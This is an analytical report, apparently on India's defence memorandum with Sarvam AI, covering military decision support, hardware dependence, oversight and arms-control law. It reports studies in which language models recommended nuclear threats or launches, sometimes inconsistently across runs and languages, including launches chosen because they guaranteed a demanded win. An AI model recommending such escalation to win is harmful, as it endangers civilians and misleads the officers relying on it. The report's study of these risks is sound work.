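It may take years to settle which explanation is right, but a military customer can already learn from the disagreement. Officers nearly always give a staff an objective, such as retaking a post by Friday. Of League and Dawson's three versions, the one that went badly is the closest to this practice, because it includes an objective.

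### Would the same question get the same advice?

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), looks more like ordinary decision support. It asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed options in each of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

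The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of escalation answers. That is far more reassuring than Payne's result, although a crisis can't build up over many turns in a single question. Nuclear threats were much more common. Averaged over the eight models, threats and use together made up 11.2 percent of answers when advising India, 19.9 percent for Pakistan, 9.6 percent for the United States and 31.1 percent for North Korea. The researchers avoid calling this bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that reflects its policy might be accurate.

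For a headquarters, the models' inconsistency may be more troubling than the averages. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one well-argued recommendation and can't tell that a second attempt might have produced a different one. Asking five times and showing how much the answers vary would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't correct an error the model makes consistently. Consistent answers also aren't necessarily cautious, since Gemini gave the steadiest answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

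The language of the question can also affect a model's advice, which is a concern for Sarvam because its main strength is Indian languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the final turn of a board game in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When that country was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

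Changing the language didn't always make models less likely to launch. In the same situation, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs, 13 percent of Japanese runs and every French and Portuguese run. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The set-up was extreme: the prompt required a win, and launching guaranteed one at no risk. Touchent tested no Indian language, and none of the three studies that name their models included Sarvam's. A Sarvam system may or may not give an officer the same advice in Hindi as in English. HQ IDS could check in an afternoon by asking it a few hundred questions in both languages.

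### How far do the replies go?

Nobody has proposed that Sarvam's models advise on nuclear weapons, and the armed forces could avoid the risk shown in these experiments by using language models for narrower jobs, such as ranking patrol reports, where the model has no option to launch anything. That is a good safeguard for most of the uses the memorandum seems to cover, but a weaker one for a general assistant on a headquarters network, because officers will ask it about whatever is on their minds, including during a crisis.

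Better prompting is another common suggestion. Prompts clearly have large effects, but those effects are hard to predict. When Touchent added an instruction unrelated to war, to carry out all internal analysis in English, Claude Sonnet's launch rate in English rose from 40 to 93 percent. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, telling models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible significantly increased nuclear recommendations from three of the eight models, but barely changed those from some others. A prompt that makes one version of a model cautious needs testing again when Sarvam replaces the model, as it did in November.

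Critics also ask what human officers would have done. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether a nuclear option in 11 percent of answers is high. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so sharply that a fair sample would need a wide range of them. They do cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. HQ IDS is better placed than most researchers to make the comparison, because it has hundreds of officers who could answer the same questions as the model, in the same time, before anyone uses the model for real work.

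### Trusting the tool too much or too little

A person accepts or rejects the output of all these systems, so a lot depends on how people treat it. Vikramaditya, drawing on a 2025 study by an American research centre, warns that AI output can carry an "aura of technical authority", and that people tend to defer to automated recommendations, especially when working fast. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes an analyst, Zhao, who expects that very short timelines will give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI.

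Better software can make this worse. In the illustration with 10,000 objects, an officer with one detector soon learns that most alarms are false and checks each one carefully. With two independent sensors, 18 of 22 alarms are correct, and the officer gets into the habit of approving them all. The four false alarms are objects that both sensors misidentified, so a tired officer is likely to misidentify them too.

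India's joint staff has thought about this danger. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, whom Joshi identifies as the Deputy Chief of the Integrated Defence Staff, described a scenario in which an AI system recommends a strike and the commander overrules it. The supposed enemy troops turn out to be civilians leaving the area, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, a summary of his talk. The story is a good argument for keeping a human in charge, but it leaves out how the commander knew, which is the most useful detail. He might have had a call from a patrol, another camera angle, or ten more minutes. An officer who sees only the picture that the system has already fused and labelled has very little basis for overruling it.

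Officers could also trust the software too little. CENJOWS describes Indian decision-making as hierarchical and inclined to prefer intuition to analysis. In a headquarters like that, a senior officer could reject a correct warning from the software on a hunch, and the services would have paid for a system that has no effect on decisions.

These warnings come from informed people, but they are weaker evidence than a measurement, which would be fairly simple to make. HQ IDS could give two groups of officers the same 100 cases, show one group the tool's advice, and make that advice wrong in ten of them. If officers without the tool got three of those ten wrong and officers with it got seven wrong, relying on the tool would have led to four more errors, to be weighed against any gains on the other 90 cases. No such results for Indian officers appear to be public.

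### Simulated opponents and tutors

Of the announced uses, military training is the one where a language model's mistakes do the least immediate harm. For a wargame, designers give the model a role, a description of the situation and a set of aims. The model proposes a move, a human or software referee works out the consequences, and the model receives the updated situation for the next turn. A small staff college could run wargames at any hour without borrowing officers to play the enemy.

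The National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University in the United States tried this in an Arctic wargame for NATO defence attachés, with an AI playing the adversary. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the AI kept up effective pressure on the human players but behaved too sensibly. Even with structured prompts and a simple model of Russian priorities, it could give too little weight to leaders' psychology, the regime's interests and political volatility.

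League and Dawson found that the model in their Napoleonic games repeated history, with France always invading Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. An Indian exercise would probably have the same problem, and a model might imitate a Pakistani or Chinese commander poorly in ways the students couldn't detect. Payne's model players never conceded anything, and officers who trained against such an opponent for a year might come to believe that real adversaries never do either.

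Panda and Reddie would rather keep people as the players and use AI to support them. A model could write the scenario and the news reports released during play, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, help a team think through the enemy's options, and sort hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. These tasks are close to the drafting and summarising that Sarvam's models already seem suited to, and an instructor can read the material before the students do.

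A tutor is a simpler product. It might set questions in Tamil or Hindi on a chapter of an artillery manual, mark the answers, and return the next day to whatever the student got wrong. Its typical failure, which has the same cause as the invented load limit, is to occasionally mark a right answer wrong or teach something that isn't in the manual. A staff officer with 20 years' service might notice, but a recruit would have no reason to doubt it. Instructors could reduce the risk by having the tutor use questions they have already checked and letting the model write only the explanations.

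## How much of the system would India control?

India would have firm control of the models and its own military data, but much weaker control of the chips used to run the models. Sarvam trained its two public language models on American chips, and no Indian company appears to sell a substitute. If the United States cut off supplies, the installed chips would keep working, but over time spare parts would run short and new models would be delayed.

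Public accounts of the memorandum don't cover how much of the system India would control. Business Standard links the agreement to a government push to build AI in India "using Indian data and compute". Indian compute could mean processors designed by an Indian company or American processors located in India.

The table below goes through the system layer by layer. Neither party has published a design, so the table is based on the assumption that the military systems would resemble the ones Sarvam already runs.

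| Layer | Who controls it today | If foreign suppliers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them and the US government controls their export | Installed chips keep working, but replacements stop |
| Servers | Mostly foreign makers, though India has a design of its own | India could build servers but would lack processors for them |
| Data centre | Indian operators such as Yotta | Little immediate effect, with slower repairs later |
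| System software | Largely Nvidia, plus IBM in one of Sarvam's offerings | Most installed software keeps working, without fixes |
| Model parameters (weights) | Sarvam, though anyone may copy the public ones | No effect on existing copies |
| Training data | Sarvam for the base models, the armed forces for their own records | Existing copies remain, but new foreign datasets may not arrive |
| Applications | Sarvam, or the ministry if a contract gives it the code | Little effect unless an application relies on a foreign online service |
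| Staff | Sarvam, under Indian law | Engineers lose the suppliers' technical help |
| Company ownership | The founders, HCLTech and several investment funds, some of them American | Investors could withhold new money but couldn't take back the models |

### Indian-made and Indian-hosted hardware

Sarvam used at least 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors for training, according to Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, hosted the processors.

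If an H100 is in India, Indian police can guard the building, an Indian court can give orders to its owner, and the data can stay in the country. But Nvidia designed the chip in California, a Taiwanese company made it, and the US government decides whether Nvidia may ship another. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped it that May, shortly before companies had to comply.

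A ban would weaken the system gradually, as processors failed. If HQ IDS had 100 processors and 5 percent failed each year, about 77 would still work after five years, the length of the memorandum. About 25 spares bought in advance would replace the losses, so a small military system could get through a long ban fairly cheaply. A national programme to train AI models couldn't, because it needs thousands of newer chips to keep up with foreign laboratories.

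Sarvam plans to address the hardware problem by running its software on Rudra servers from C-DAC, the government's supercomputer builder. The two will also develop and demonstrate products together for government and "strategic-sector" customers. Sarvam describes the result as Indian "from silicon to application", but doesn't identify the processors inside the servers. The first PARAM Rudra supercomputers, which C-DAC built from its own servers, used Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators. Unless C-DAC has since replaced both, the most important parts of its servers are still foreign.

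C-DAC's existing machines are also small by the standards of model training. The electronics ministry told parliament that AIRAWAT, an AI computer it set up with C-DAC, can do 200 petaflops, or 200 million billion operations a second. An H100 does roughly one petaflop in the number format commonly used for training, so AIRAWAT is equal on paper to about 200 H100s, a twentieth of the number Sarvam used. But that would be plenty to run Sarvam's models in several headquarters.

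India designs some processors of its own. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, mentions two families, SHAKTI and VEGA, along with custom AI chips in development and ten approved semiconductor projects. SHAKTI and VEGA are general-purpose designs and can't do the work of an H100. BharatGen, the government-backed model developer, signed its own memorandum in April 2026 with two companies of the L&T engineering group to design and build an Indian AI computing platform, according to W.Media's *BharatGen and L&T sign MoU to build India’s Sovereign AI compute platform* (2026). These projects may matter a great deal in the 2030s, but they are unlikely to replace Nvidia's chips in any system the armed forces start using before Sarvam's memorandum expires in about 2031.

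### The government's processors and subsidy

The IndiaAI Mission, which chose Sarvam to build a sovereign model, runs a shared pool of more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, and 1,050 of Google's equivalent chips. Companies rent them by the hour. PIB puts the price at under Rs 100, compared with more than Rs 200 on the world market, while CIO&Leader's *India is betting $1.3 billion on AI* puts it at under Rs 65.

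Using 4,096 processors around the clock for 30 days comes to about 2.9 million processor-hours. At Rs 65 an hour, that would cost Rs 19 crore (about $2 million), about Rs 40 crore less than at Rs 200 an hour. The government also covers up to 25 percent of the computing costs of startups that build sovereign models, through grants and equity. PIB doesn't say how much of this support Sarvam received.

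The pool makes imported processors affordable for Indian companies and gives the government some control over who uses them in an emergency, but it does not reduce India's need to import them.

The government is setting up a separate, secure cluster of 3,000 "next-generation" processors for sovereign and strategic uses, which is closer to what the armed forces would need. It has fewer chips than Sarvam used for training, though each should be considerably faster than an H100. PIB doesn't name the chips' supplier or list the armed forces as users. The cluster could be late. A parliamentary committee warned in 2026 that unrealistic budgets and slow release of funds were holding back India's AI and semiconductor programmes, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives*.

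Buildings and electricity are easier for India to provide. In February 2026 Sarvam signed a memorandum with the state of Odisha that includes a planned 50-megawatt AI facility, according to the company. If each processor used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site could power about 33,000 of them. Sarvam would still have to buy the processors abroad.

### What the defence ministry told parliament

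The defence ministry told a parliamentary committee that India relied on imported accelerators (GPUs) and that "this strategic dependence has to be broken" through a government initiative. The committee had asked what policies and investments would prepare India for military AI. The ministry's reply appears in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), presented to parliament on 30 March.

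The ministry also told the committee that the nation needed language models for strategic applications. It said that models for work between government bodies differ from models that serve citizens, and that building them would require money and datasets that various departments hold. By that distinction, Sarvam's experience may carry over only in part, because its best-documented government work serves citizens.

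The ministry's list of necessary changes included a "classified Defence Data & Compute backbone", repositories of sovereign models, open technical standards and secure supply chains for AI hardware. The backbone sounds much like the sovereign infrastructure described in Sarvam's announcement seven months later. It isn't public whether anyone has started building the backbone, or whether the memorandum is a step towards it.

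The sentence about breaking the dependence comes from the ministry's evidence. The committee didn't adopt it as a finding, though CIO&Leader presents it as a candid statement by the report itself. In its recommendation on defence, the committee asks the ministry to explain how it will deal with the difficulties raised by autonomous weapons. The recommendation doesn't mention processors or strategic language models, but the committee's general observations do touch on the subject. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* lists limited computing facilities among three basic barriers to large-scale AI in India, and growing dependence on third parties among the difficulties of adopting it.

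The ministry has told parliament about a weakness that it would like the rest of the government to fix, but there was no finding, which would have put some pressure on the government to respond.

### System software

To run on chips, a model needs drivers, mathematical libraries and programs that spread the work over many processors. Sarvam gets much of this software from Nvidia. Nvidia's account lists the network equipment that links the processors, software for training and serving models, and an online service that helps deploy them.

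These products would fail in different ways. Nvidia publishes the source code of its main training software, so Indian engineers could keep a copy and maintain it themselves. Much of the lower-level software is closed. Installed copies would keep working, but nobody in India could easily fix a security flaw in them. The online service is the most exposed because the foreign company that runs it can switch it off. A military system would do best to avoid it, and an air-gapped one couldn't use it.

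IBM, another American company, announced a collaboration with Sarvam on 31 July 2026. IBM is to supply Sovereign Core, the platform on which Sarvam's models would run for governments and regulated businesses (IBM, 2026). Sarvam says that customers keep their data on infrastructure they control, and that departments can test systems at an IBM centre in Lucknow before using them. The examples given are public services and paperwork, and neither company mentions the armed forces, so the collaboration may have no connection with Chanakya.

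Sarvam uses the word "sovereign" in two ways. In its work with C-DAC, it means Indian software running on Indian hardware. In its partnership with IBM, it means the customer controls where the system runs and who sees the data, though IBM, an American company, develops the platform. Both are useful, but only the first would reduce the effect of an American ban. If IBM stopped supporting its platform, customers would lose updates. The two announcements don't describe the licence terms that would determine whether the installed software kept running.

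### Training a model and running one

An export ban would affect the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones. Sarvam's compressed 105B model runs on one card. A common rule of thumb for training is six arithmetic operations for every active parameter and every token of text. For Sarvam 105B, that gives:

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations

An H100 working at a third of its peak speed does about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, one card would need about 70 years to do the work, and 4,096 cards would need roughly a week. Experiments, failed runs and the later stages of training add a lot of time.

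A trained model is a file, and the compressed version of this one would fit on a memory stick. The Apache licence on the models Sarvam released in early 2026 is perpetual and irrevocable, so neither a foreign government nor a future owner of Sarvam could lawfully withdraw copies the Army already had.

Sarvam could perhaps still build a successor, though it would be harder. If its planned trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, training would take about 12 times as many operations, or about 11 weeks on the same 4,096 processors. India already has enough chips for that, if Sarvam could use them for long enough. A ban would probably keep Indian training at about its present scale while laboratories elsewhere bought faster machines, and the gap could be very wide after three or four years.

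The armed forces more often need to adapt a model they already have, for example by training it on the names of new equipment. That can take only a handful of processors, and a ban on new chips wouldn't prevent it.

### Data and people

The armed forces control their own records, so no foreign company can cut off access to them. However, the defence ministry told the committee that military data lacks common standards and that units often keep their data separate, which limits training AI models on it at large scale.

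The base models' data is less Indian than the phrase "Indian data" suggests, since NVIDIA lists its own Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. Sarvam can keep foreign datasets it has already downloaded, so losing access is a smaller risk than what the data contains. Someone who plants misleading text in public data can influence the models that learn from it, and the ministry's evidence lists such poisoning among the threats to military AI. Sarvam could reduce the risk by checking its sources, though 12 trillion tokens are too many for people to read.

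Control also depends on fairly few engineers. They work under Indian law and no foreign government can recall them, but a foreign laboratory can offer them better-paid jobs. If only five people with security clearance understood how Sarvam had adapted a model for the Navy, losing two of them could delay repairs more than losing a supplier would. To reduce this risk, HQ IDS could ask for documentation and teach its own officers to retrain the model.

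### What an air gap protects against

An air gap prevents outsiders from logging in to a system, copying its files or switching it off remotely. It also forces the developers to build a system that works without any foreign online service.

Keeping the system disconnected gives no protection against a component that someone tampered with before delivery. A modified part could fail on a set date or produce slightly wrong results under certain conditions. Nvidia's H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors, and no customer can inspect them all. Nvidia said publicly in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but India has few ways to check it. Testing samples and buying through several channels would help a little.

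Malware can also cross the air gap on the disks used to deliver updates. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It most likely arrived on a USB drive.

The air gap also doesn't stop insiders from stealing models. An engineer who installs them could copy an adapted model onto a thumb drive and take it out, along with whatever it had learned from secret reports. The usual precautions are logs, searches and a rule that two people must be present, all of which slow the work.

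Updates are slower in any case. If a headquarters accepted new software once a quarter, a flaw that became public just after one update would stay unpatched for three months. The flaw would be harder to reach than on an ordinary network, but an attacker who got in would know which flaw to exploit. Faster updates reduce this risk but leave less time to test each one for tampering.

An air gap may also give less protection to the "AI fabric" that Sarvam and HQ IDS plan to build than to a single computer room, which is fairly easy to guard. Even without an internet connection, a closed network that links sensors, ships and headquarters across India could have hundreds of entry points, and an intruder at one of them might be able to reach the rest.

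### Who owns Sarvam?

Sarvam's largest recent investor, HCLTech, is Indian, but several others are American. HCLTech supplied most of the money Sarvam raised in June 2026. According to Sarvam, the other new investor was Bessemer Venture Partners, and two existing investors, Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners, also took part. Entrepreneur India reports that Lightspeed led the 2023 round. Bessemer, Khosla and Lightspeed are American. Peak XV was the Indian and South-East Asian arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital until the two separated in 2023.

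At June's valuation of $1.5 billion, HCLTech's $150 million bought about 10 percent of Sarvam, and the other $84 million bought at most 5.6 percent. Foreigners could own half of the company only if they held more than 44 percent from earlier rounds. That seems unlikely for a startup that had raised so little before, though the full list of shareholders isn't public. The remaining $66 million of the planned round would change these shares only slightly.

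The government may also own shares in Sarvam. PIB's wording suggests it can take equity in return for some of its computing support. If it did, it might have voting rights in addition to its rights under the contract.

On these figures, Sarvam probably meets the requirement of majority Indian ownership for the defence ministry's top buying category. India's general rules on foreign investment are looser. In 2020 the government allowed foreigners to own, without prior approval, up to 74 percent of a company seeking a new defence manufacturing licence. A company that supplies only software may not need such a licence.

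Minority investors can't order Sarvam to stop serving the Indian armed forces. They may have a contractual right to block a sale or a new share issue. American sanctions could force American funds to sell their shares. A sale of the whole company would be a bigger threat to Indian control. HQ IDS could guard against it with a contract that requires its consent to any change of ownership.

### Is a domestic model worth the cost?

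The best argument for domestic AI is what happened on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

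The two models were unavailable for 19 days, while India's fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four. A headquarters that had built its planning tools on one of those models could have been without the tools for the whole of a conflict that length.

Indian officials were already worried before this episode. In April, Business Today linked India's plans to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's own limits on military use. The June order showed that even when a supplier is willing, its government can overrule it at short notice.

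Independence means using a weaker model, but a foreign government is most likely to cut off access to a foreign model during a crisis, when a military needs it most. In an invented example, a foreign model handles 80 percent of a staff's tasks well and a domestic one handles 60 percent. Even if the foreign model were unavailable for 19 days every year, it would still average about 76 percent. That average is misleading for a military because it counts a day in a crisis the same as any other day.

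The June episode supports running models in India more than it supports training them there. Anthropic could withdraw its models because customers used them through services that Anthropic or its partners operated. Nobody could have withdrawn OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from an Indian computer that already had a copy. That model also outscored the early 2026 version of Sarvam 105B in independent tests. The armed forces could get most of the protection by downloading a good foreign model and running it themselves.

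Sarvam's models have some advantages over a downloaded one. They handle Indian languages well, and the people who trained them are in Bengaluru and can retrain them. India would also know more about what went into them, which matters when many of the strongest open-weight alternatives are Chinese. If India relied on a foreign model, the developer could stop publishing its parameters at any time, leaving India with an ageing copy and no experience of building its own. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, asks whether building foundation models is "a strategic imperative for India or a premature ambition". For the armed forces, maintaining the ability to build them is probably worth paying for even while the models are second-rate.

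India would still depend on American chips. The department that ordered Anthropic's models withdrawn also administers the export controls on Nvidia's processors. An Indian model running on American chips would easily survive a short dispute with Washington, but keeping it running would get harder the longer the dispute lasted. HQ IDS could buy spare processors now, and over the five years of the memorandum they might do more for India's independence than a better model would.

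## What would human oversight require?

The only mention of human oversight in Sarvam's release is the phrase "human oversight retained on operational decisions". That phrase could describe a headquarters where officers spend an hour on each target or one where a single officer presses "approve" twice a minute. The difference depends on which decisions count as operational and on how much time and information people have when they make them, none of which the release specifies.

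### Which decisions are operational?

Suppose a brigade's drones and radars produce 400 detections in one night. Software drops 300 of them as duplicates or farm traffic, merges the other 100 into 60 objects, labels 25 of them as military and ranks those 25. An officer sees the top ten on her screen and chooses three, and the guns fire at two of them.

On the narrowest reading, the only operational decision is the order to fire, which the officer still makes. But the software has already made most of the choices that led to it. If one of the detections it dropped showed a bus stopping beside the second target, she would approve the strike without knowing there was a reason to object. Nor did anyone decide to leave the eleventh object on the list alone, though it might have been the most dangerous.

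The word "retained" could have a much broader meaning. Staff officers now sort, discard and rank reports by hand, so if people retained every decision they make today, the software could only advise on each one. Somebody would still have to look at all 400 detections, and the system would save very little work. It seems unlikely that either party meant this.

A workable rule would probably let the software discard reports and have officers check a random sample of the discards. If six of the 300 discards were mistakes, an officer who checked 30 of them would have about a 47 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. Over a week of similar nights, the chance would be about 99 percent. At half a minute per report, the check would take 15 minutes a night.

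In ordinary military usage, "operational" covers decisions other than strikes, such as sending a patrol into a valley or moving a ship closer to a disputed line. Either could get people killed, so a tool that recommends convoy routes might need oversight too, even though it has nothing to do with targeting.

India's military leaders have talked mostly about final approval. At Ran Samvad 2026, a joint conference in Bengaluru, they agreed that AI could suggest options and process data quickly, but humans had to stay "in the loop" for final approval, according to Indian Masterminds' *AI in Warfare Is Rising, But Humans Still Matter*. This is close to the narrow reading. It would be a real safeguard but would leave the discarding and ranking to the software.

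### Approving, interrupting or setting the goal

People can oversee a machine in several ways. For example, an airbase might use a gun to shoot down drones. If a human is "in the loop", the software tracks a drone and aims, but the gun fires only when an operator presses a button. If the human is "on the loop", the gun fires after perhaps ten seconds unless the operator stops it. If the human is "out of the loop", the operator switches the gun on, sets it to shoot anything small and unidentified in one block of airspace, and turns to other work.

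If the operator does nothing, the gun fires in the last two cases but not in the first, which is the easiest way to tell them apart.

A gun that fires unless an operator stops it would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system under the usual definition if its targets included people, because it selects and engages them without further human action. Yet the operator could fairly be said to provide "human oversight", so Sarvam's wording gives less protection against such weapons than it first seems to. A promise that a person must approve each engagement would rule them out.

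Oversight could also weaken during the five-year term. Gowri describes three stages: people first take part throughout, then supervise and step in only when necessary, and finally let the system run with minimal intervention. She recommends keeping a human in the loop "initially". Her source for the stages is an article on data governance, where mistakes usually do much less harm than in targeting. But the idea is common, and it is hard to reconcile with the word "retained", which has no end date. If HQ IDS intends to move in stages, it should say who decides when a system is ready for the next stage, and on what evidence.

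A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several of the terms other militaries use. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the British one is "appropriate human oversight". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. "Control" sounds more demanding than "oversight", since a driving examiner can oversee a driver without steering the car. But the writer thinks the official phrases are closely related and that the procedures behind them matter more than the wording.

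The proposed remedy is a grid with three dimensions: the phase of targeting, from surveillance to assessing the effects; the tempo, from deliberate to time-sensitive; and the role of the AI, from decision support to carrying out its own recommendation. Five phases, three tempos and three roles would give 45 combinations, each with a rule. Staff at a busy headquarters may not be able to remember them all, but many of the rules would be the same.

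### The joint staff's AI policy

HQ IDS has a policy paper on AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, which would be the obvious place to define oversight for projects under the memorandum. The most useful public account of it seems to be a short review of the same title by Bose, a research intern at Security Risks Asia. He reports that the joint staff counts autonomous systems among the useful applications of AI, along with intelligence, logistics, training and command support, and that it also stresses human oversight, accountability, transparency and compliance with humanitarian norms.

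Bose wanted a deeper discussion of humanitarian law, accountability and the risk of escalation, and he wanted timelines, budgets and measurable indicators. His criticism suggests that the policy doesn't answer the hard questions about oversight, although a fuller classified document could exist. There is no public report that Sarvam must follow the policy.

### The trustworthiness framework

India's other main document is the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir V. Kamat, the chairman of DRDO, launched it on 17 October 2024. Gowri lists its five principles, which might apply to a model that recognises vehicles in drone video as follows:

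- Reliability and robustness: it still works in dust, rain and poor light.
- Safety and security: a fault doesn't cause harm, and an enemy can't easily tamper with it.
- Transparency: an officer can find out why it labelled a truck as a launcher.
- Fairness: it doesn't do much worse in one region, or on one group's vehicles, than on others.
- Privacy: it protects personal data in the video.

The examples are illustrations, not tests from the framework. Gowri describes structured criteria for use throughout development but does not describe any individual test, pass mark or testing body. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, attributes the framework to DRDO and describes it as a risk-based way to assess defence AI research and development.

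The five principles don't include human oversight. A model could do well on all of them and still send an officer more nominations than anyone could read. Transparency comes closest, since an officer can't question a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, but transparency doesn't give her time to do so.

The framework also doesn't seem to bind suppliers by itself. Gowri writes that India's governance of defence AI relies on internal practice, without explicit, enforceable rules or statutory penalties. The ministry could fix much of this without new legislation by making payment under each project contract depend on tests of the five principles.

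### Testing AI as a weapon

Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, the officer who described a commander overruling an AI system's strike recommendation, made the most specific Indian proposal on human control. He spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. The news agency PTI, whose report appears in Rediff's *AI in Defence*, spells his name Singhal and places him on the Army staff, not the joint staff, so his views may not be those of HQ IDS.

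He wanted India to establish human control "not as a slogan, but as law". That would require listing which functions AI may assist with, which it may make recommendations on, and which humans must always decide. On the night of 400 detections, AI might assist by merging duplicates and recommend a ranking, but the officer would still choose the target. It isn't clear whether he meant an act of parliament or binding military orders. Orders would be quicker to write and easier to change, though being easy to change is also a weakness.

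His second proposal was to treat AI-enabled systems as weapon systems, with the same certification and red teaming, in which testers play the enemy. He argued that a model trained on clear satellite images in a laboratory will fail on grainy pictures full of mud, smoke and deception.

This is a good argument, and it applies even to software that doesn't fire weapons, because an error in a tool that gunners use to aim can do as much harm as a faulty shell. But unlike an artillery piece, which stays much the same for years after passing its trials, a model may change, as Sarvam's November update showed. Testing AI like a weapon would therefore mean repeating at least some of the trials after each update, or refusing most updates.

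### India's position at the United Nations

India accepts that humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons but opposes a binding treaty on them, at least for now. According to IDSA, Indian diplomats argue that the law should judge a weapon by its effects rather than the technology inside it, and they point out that states banned blinding lasers without banning all lasers. They also argue that autonomy could make strikes more precise, that a treaty could hold back civilian technology, and that it is too early to regulate something states can't yet define.

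The reason is also strategic, because India has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours, one of which, China, is investing heavily in military AI. IDSA compares the issue with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refused to join because it let some countries keep weapons that others had to give up.

India prefers a voluntary political declaration on autonomous weapons, based on eleven guiding principles that states agreed on in 2019. It also wants the talks to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. India chaired the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018. In December 2023, only India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons.

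India has also been wary of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments organise outside the UN. DICS's *Military AI Governance*, a set of notes from an exam-coaching company, says India refused to sign the 2026 summit's declaration. The source is weak, but the refusal would fit India's preference for the CCW.

India has been readier to take part in discussions of military AI more broadly. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 21 October that India had co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on the subject, held in Geneva in June 2026. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reports that she also said India had developed a domestic framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy, with principles that include reliability,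 safety and transparency. Those principles match ETAI's. Sarvam announced the memorandum six days after her speech, and the widely reported parts of its release do not mention the framework.

In its written submission to the UN on military AI, India called human judgement and oversight essential for reducing risks and complying with humanitarian law. It also argued that any regulation should apply to uses of AI, not to the technology or its components. This position is reasonable, but without limits on the technology itself, India needs clear rules for how soldiers may use it. The public terms of the memorandum contain almost none.

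At CCW talks in Geneva on 21 November, states agreed to open a path towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. Most wanted a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the final text left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The political declaration India prefers is therefore still possible.

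At the Security Council a few days later, India urged states to keep human oversight, international law and national sovereignty central to the use of AI in conflict, according to News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026). In her statement to the same debate, *ICRC president* (2026), Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control.

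Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect Sarvam's work much. If an officer approves every strike, the system isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, even if she has very little time to decide. For decision support, India's own rules will probably matter more than anything states agree in Geneva.

### The duty to review new weapons

Humanitarian law puts three main limits on an attack. Distinction means soldiers may attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires soldiers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians. India accepts that all three apply to military AI.

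Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. India is a party to the four Geneva Conventions but not to this protocol, so Article 36 doesn't bind it as a treaty rule.

Lawyers disagree about whether other states must carry out such reviews anyway. The ICRC argues that they must, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which of its weapons are illegal. India supports the eleven guiding principles, one of which calls for this kind of review. That is a political commitment, not a treaty obligation, and India doesn't appear to have published a procedure for meeting it.

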